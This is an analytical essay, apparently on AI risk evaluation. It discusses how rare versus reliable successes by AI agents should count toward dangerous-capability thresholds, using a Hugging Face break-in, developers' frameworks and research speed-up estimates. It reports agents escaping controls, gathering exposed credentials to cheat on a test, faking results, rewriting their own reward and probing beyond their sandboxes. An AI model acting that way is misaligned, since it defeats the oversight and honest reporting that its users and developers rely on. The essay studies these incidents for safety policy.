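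The models could differ in how often they tried or in how often their tries succeeded. If both succeeded in 60% of their tries, Astra tried in about 49% of runs and Sol in 10.5%, which would be a difference in propensity. If both tried in 30% of runs, Astra succeeded in 97% of its tries and Sol in 21%, which would be a difference in ability. Astra's overall success rate of 29.2% is the product of these two rates, so each must be at least 29.2%.

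An evaluator could separate the two by recording every attempt, successful or not, and by ordering the agent to attack in a separate set of runs. But the success rate under orders may differ from the rate in unrequested attacks, because an agent acting on its own may attack only when it sees an easy opening.

Propensity hardly matters to someone worried about misuse, because the attacker will tell the agent to attack. The rate of unrequested attacks may be the most useful number for a company that runs thousands of agents on ordinary work. It estimates how often the company will have an incident, provided its agents have similar tools, instructions and opportunities to those in the test.

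METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by conduct, using one scale for how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intentions and another for what it did to avoid detection. An agent that uses an exposed password could score high on both without showing much technical skill. Conduct can also vary among agents in the same episode. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* mentions one agent that worked out what the Hugging Face attack was, judged it malicious and declined to take part.

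### How a review graded the demonstrations

Researchers have also produced many deliberate demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies and looked for evidence of eight properties, including deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown, that could contribute to loss of control. Loss of control here means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

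Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. A study that did badly enough on any one of these counted as "speculative", however striking its result. The others were judged "weakly" or "highly" plausible or implausible, depending on their quality and on which way the evidence pointed.

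The overall judgement was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. No study got the top mark for how well its results hold outside the experiment. Only one was strong enough for a "highly" judgement, and it found evidence against models being aware of their own situation. For self-copying, one study found evidence for the ability and the other found evidence against it, so the verdict was "speculative".

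Uuk and colleagues still counted rare successes as evidence. In one of the studies, models that researchers had trained on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring went on to rewrite their own reward less than 1% of the time, although no one had taught them to do so. Uuk and colleagues graded the study as weak evidence in favour, and took the low rate as a sign that the behaviour was rare, not that the models lacked the ability. Their main reservation was that the training was artificial.

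These grades depend a good deal on the raters' standards. Six of the eight properties would be "speculative" under stricter scoring, and two would be "highly plausible" under more generous scoring. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, so striking positive results are probably over-represented.

Uuk and colleagues ended their search for studies in August 2025, so their review doesn't grade the 2026 incidents. The Hugging Face attack would probably score higher than the experiments on whether the result holds in the real world, because it involved a real company. Uuk and colleagues say that responsible researchers may never be able to meet this standard for the most dangerous properties. The attack would score lower as evidence that AI systems seek power, because the agents escaped controls and gathered credentials to cheat on a test, as far as METR could tell.

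### How much weight an episode deserves

One argument for giving a real attack more weight than many artificial tests is that a single success can disprove a safety claim. If a developer says that agents can't get out of its test environment, one escape proves the claim wrong, even if 10,000 other runs are uneventful. A real attack can also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test. Running single agents more often would not have shown what hundreds of them could do with a shared message board. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

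How much an episode should change an estimate of frequency depends on the number of attempts. Suppose an observer thinks that either one in ten large test campaigns leads to a break-in at another company or one in 1,000 does, and is 90% confident in the lower rate. If a break-in happens in the only campaign anyone has run, the observer should become about 92% confident in the higher rate. But suppose developers have run 500 campaigns, and the observer hears only that at least one led to a break-in. There was a 39% chance of this even at the lower rate, so confidence in the higher rate should rise only from 10% to about 22%. If the observer then learns that the other 499 campaigns had no break-ins, the lower rate becomes far more likely.

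The case against generalising is that the same conditions may never recur. OpenAI describes the attack as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The research model was never meant for release, and the safeguards customers get were off. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues more narrowly in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, although they do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

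But some of the agents' behaviour in this episode had also appeared elsewhere. In May, agents had tried to get around their restrictions while working on a spreadsheet and looking for a missing scientific file. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of the research model's training, where it sometimes earned a reward. METR notes reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, and has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. This list has no denominator either, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. But the incidents make it hard to dismiss the agents' conduct as a peculiarity of one test, even though the break-in at Hugging Face depended on particular weaknesses and on credentials that happened to be exposed that week.

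## What developers and evaluators count as having reached a dangerous capability

The large AI companies publish capability thresholds to settle before a test which results would make them add safeguards. Most of these thresholds describe something a model can do, or help someone do, but give no success rate.

### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and the use of AI to improve AI. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and even during development if the model reaches Critical.

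For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Both conditions concern whether an agent can do something at all. The word "many" also requires breadth, which is different from reliability. An agent could break into 50 kinds of system but succeed against each only once in 1,000 runs.

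The High threshold for biology is based on uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A model meets it by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The Critical threshold for AI research requires either an agent that is better than human research scientists or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. The need to sustain that pace comes closest to a reliability requirement, but it applies to a company's progress rather than an agent's runs.

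According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the 2025 wording for hacking.

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy and reports on them in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains two. A model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It has reached CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. A third threshold, for AI research, is reached when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the CB-2 and AI research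 thresholds, so the same name may stand for different standards in different years.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on uplift. A model reaches the threshold for hacking if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks so much that the expected additional harm is severe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) names the kinds of risk that developers must assess, including large-scale cyberattacks, but leaves them to define their own measurable risk tiers.

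| Threshold | What it requires |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Being able to do it at all, across many systems |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Uplift to a novice |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | An ability, or a fivefold speed-up that lasts |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Uplift to a person with basic training |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replacing rare experts |
| Anthropic, AI research | A twofold speed-up |
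| Google DeepMind, hacking | Uplift that adds severe expected harm |
| EU code of practice | Tiers that each developer defines |

Uplift depends on the user as well as on the model's success rate. A user who can spot bad answers may get a lot of help from a model that is usually wrong. Even a model that is always right gives little help to someone who already has the information. A test of uplift therefore has to include people, or at least a defensible estimate of what they would have achieved without the model.

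### How the tests are scored

A scoring rule can be stricter or looser than the capability threshold it is used to test. In Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), a hacking challenge counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt would solve about 23% of challenges with five attempts at each and about 79% with 30. This rule suits a threshold about what attackers can do with repeated attempts, but it does not measure how reliably the agent succeeds.

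A score is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs the agent had at each task and how many had to succeed. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An agent that finds each flaw in 20% of runs would score about 20% with one run per flaw, and about 89% with ten runs per flaw if one success was enough.

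The following table shows what OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra, and accounts of the Mythos 5.2 system card, give alongside several results:

| Test and model | Result | Runs or scoring rule given with it | Passing mark given with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, exploits for known flaws (Astra) | 100% | None | None |
| 20 recent flaws in a browser engine (Astra) | Higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
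| Published flaws (Mythos 5.2) | 89.6% of 1,829 | None | None |
| ExploitGym (Mythos 5.2) | 341 of 869 tasks | None | None |
| Planning work on viruses that infect bacteria (Mythos 5.2) | No score above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Graders; 16 participants | None |
| Speed of AI progress (Mythos 5.2) | 1.88 times the earlier pace | 100 refits of the trend | 2 |

Only the last row has a number that would have changed the verdict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains about this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and asks what biology or hacking result would have made Anthropic decide differently. He agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but describes the general method as gathering data and then going by "vibes".

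In the biology exercise, 13 of the 16 participants believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These are opinions about what would have happened without the model, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than a comparison with teams that worked without it. The feasibility scores were also low, and a model can save people weeks of work on a plan that would probably fail.

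When two companies see similar results, the wording of their thresholds matters as much as the scoring. Mythos 5.2 and Astra both came close to the maximum score on ExploitBench. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's upper tier for hacking. That tier requires a model to carry out operations "completely and autonomously", develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay inside a network. Both verdicts may be correct, because a model could write excellent exploits and still fail to complete a long intrusion.

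### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on strong results in internal tests over the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI continued testing but paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

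"Cannot rule out" meant that OpenAI could no longer show that Astra was unable to do what the threshold describes. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra could do it. Good scores on proxy tests are enough to justify saying "cannot rule out", and a single working exploit might be too.

On 1 September, OpenAI went further and named Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three main pieces of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that information about those flaws had been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and used two flaws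 that nobody had reported.

The third piece of evidence came from tests led by experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These are single successes. The announcement's text doesn't give the number of attempts behind them, and the Critical threshold doesn't require one. That is reasonable for a search for flaws, because an attacker loses little from failed attempts.

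The evidence that the agent could attack a broad range of systems is weaker. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, even with 20 further flaws in a browser engine. OpenAI had to infer that an agent able to defeat two such difficult targets could also defeat others. The amount of human help is also unclear. The threshold requires success without human intervention, while OpenAI's summary describes success without a person "guiding each step", which would allow an expert to choose the target and occasionally steer the work.

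Still, the inference seems sound. Browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended programs in ordinary use, and two very different successes are unlikely to be flukes. Astra also succeeded in every completed run on AISI's Zero Energy network, which suggests its hacking skill went beyond a few lucky finds.

### The twofold speed-up

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on the overall pace of progress, not on the outcome of single runs. An agent could fail at most of the tasks its users give it and still double the pace of research if its successes saved enough time. A brilliant idea from an agent wouldn't cross the threshold unless research as a whole sped up.

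Anthropic measures that progress with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In simplified form:

speed-up = points gained per month recently / points gained per month before

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

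The remaining question is how much of the speed-up counts. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration "attributable" to AI. If AI caused two-thirds of the increase from 1 to 1.9, for example, AI alone would account for a speed-up of 1.6, which is below 2.

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, believing on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If the tasks it sped up took 55% of the time needed to develop a model and the rest took as long as before, a twelvefold gain would only double the overall pace. Individual productivity gains therefore don't measure how much faster the whole company works, and staff can easily exaggerate them in a poll.

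In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

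Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, gave the speed-up as 1.88 (interval 1.62 to 2.28). Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible because the first is about a particular model and the second is about the company's expected progress. The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models.

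With the same estimate, the answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Has Anthropic crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|
| The whole interval must be at least 2 | No |
| The best estimate must be at least 2 | No |
| A speed-up of 2 must be impossible to rule out | Yes |
| Anthropic must observe or expect a speed-up of 2 | Yes, from 10 November |

Mowshowitz argues for the third rule. He thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 itself as past the threshold, because 32 of the company's 100 refits of the trend gave a speed-up of at least 2. OpenAI used a rule of this kind for Astra on 7 August. If Anthropic had done the same, the private August report would probably have been enough.

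Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR also concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was more cautious, writing that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to determine by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

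Outsiders can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers accelerate too.

### Arguing from failed tests

Until recently, developers mostly defended releasing a model by arguing that it was too weak to cause severe harm. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI attributes its confidence up to then to its models' limitations. Developers support this argument with tests that the model failed.

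Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out how to build one for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Their template breaks the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities into smaller claims, in roughly this order:

1. Identify the ways in which someone could use the model to cause serious harm.
2. For each, choose test tasks that stand in for the real attack.
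3. Decide how to run the tests, including the tools and other conditions.
4. Show that the results are low enough to support the claim.

The second step needs tasks that are no harder than the real attack. If an agent can't exploit a flaw on an undefended practice server, it probably can't exploit the same flaw on a guarded one. But if the practice task is harder than the real attack, failing it proves little. Showing that an agent is dangerous requires tasks at least as hard as the real attack, since success on an easy task is weak evidence of success on a hard one.

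In the third step, the agent should get as many attempts as the attacker has in the threat model. Wei and colleagues advise adding attempts until the score stops rising, which has the same purpose. Ten failed runs prove little if an attacker could try 1,000 times. If an attack allows only one try, counting a single success in 1,000 runs as a dangerous capability would set an unreasonably high standard for safety.

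One success can therefore defeat the argument that an agent is unable to do something dangerous, without proving that the agent is dangerous. A developer in that position cannot rule the capability out, as OpenAI could not in August.

Tests in which a model never shows a behavior can also support claims about propensity, with similar limits. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's true rate could still be nearly 6% if OpenAI ran 50 such tests, or about 0.6% if it ran 500. A change of setting may matter more than this uncertainty, since a pre-release version of Astra did attack targets outside its task in AISI's simulation.

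Outside reviewers can also reject the developer's argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been low, but a developer who relies on a safety case has to support its conclusion with reasons that others can check.

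Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to rely on safeguards to argue that the model is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release, with isolation and monitoring in addition to training the model to behave well. The required level of assurance is often as vague as the capability thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, objects that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

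### A single indicator or a continuous measure

In 2024, METR argued for a continuous measure of agents' abilities over a single indicator of danger. A yes-or-no test of whether an agent can copy itself, for instance, shows no progress until an agent succeeds. A continuous measure, such as METR's time horizon, can show how fast agents are approaching that ability while there is still time to prepare.

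Anthropic's index has the same advantage. According to Mowshowitz, a rise of five points roughly doubles an agent's chance of success at a given task. This can only hold while the chance is well below 50%, where a pass-or-fail test with a 50% threshold would show no change.

A continuous measure still needs a cut-off. Anthropic had an estimate to two decimal places, with an interval, and people still disagreed about whether it had passed the cut-off. General measures are also less closely tied to any particular harm. An agent may gain five points by getting better at mathematics, which hardly matters to someone defending a network. The index is more useful for deciding when to run expensive tests of specific dangers than for replacing those tests.

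### Too early or too late

Critics of counting a single success can argue that a fluke may trigger burdensome safeguards that add very little safety. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Restrictions also keep tools from defenders. A Mozilla engineer reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws in the Firefox browser. In early testing of Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, Anthropic's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than they had with Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust as before, so many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

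Supporters of counting a single success can reply that it need not trigger every precaution. OpenAI's August decision led to a pause in some internal work and 25 more days of testing, which could have shown that Astra was below the threshold. A developer who suspects a fluke can also run the agent again, which usually costs a small fraction of what delaying a release would.

People who object to requiring reliable success worry about how long reliability takes to appear. In a hypothetical series of seven models, each is twice as likely as the one before to complete an attack, and the developer runs each model ten times. One possible rule would add safeguards after any success, while another would add them only after the same model succeeds at least five times.

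| Model | Chance per run | Any success has triggered safeguards | Five in ten has triggered them | An attacker with ten attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | practically never | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 26% | practically never | 18% |
| 3 | 4% | 51% | practically never | 34% |
| 4 | 8% | 79% | under 1% | 57% |
| 5 | 16% | 96% | 1% | 83% |
| 6 | 32% | over 99% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 64% | practically always | 91% | practically always |

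By the sixth model, an attacker with ten attempts almost always succeeds, yet there is still an 80% chance that the stricter rule has not led to any safeguards. The looser rule does not lead to safeguards especially early, because with only ten runs it is more likely than not to miss the first two models.

Supporters of reliability can answer that the last column assumes ten attempts with no penalty for failure. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the sixth model succeeds only 32% of the time, and the stricter rule looks much less reckless. Supporters can also set the required rate lower or act on a forecast, as Anthropic does with its "observe or expect" wording. A forecast might be needed because, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, the company has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

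Relying on a forecast also has a weakness, because the developer both makes the forecast and bears the burden of acting on it. METR published its doubts about the July models in November, almost four months later, when Anthropic had already trained their successors. For harms where a failed attempt can be retried, the better rule is to impose temporary controls after any verified success, then use repeated runs to decide whether to keep them. Before those runs begin, the developer should also publish how many there will be and what result would lift the controls, since it will be under pressure to release the model afterwards.
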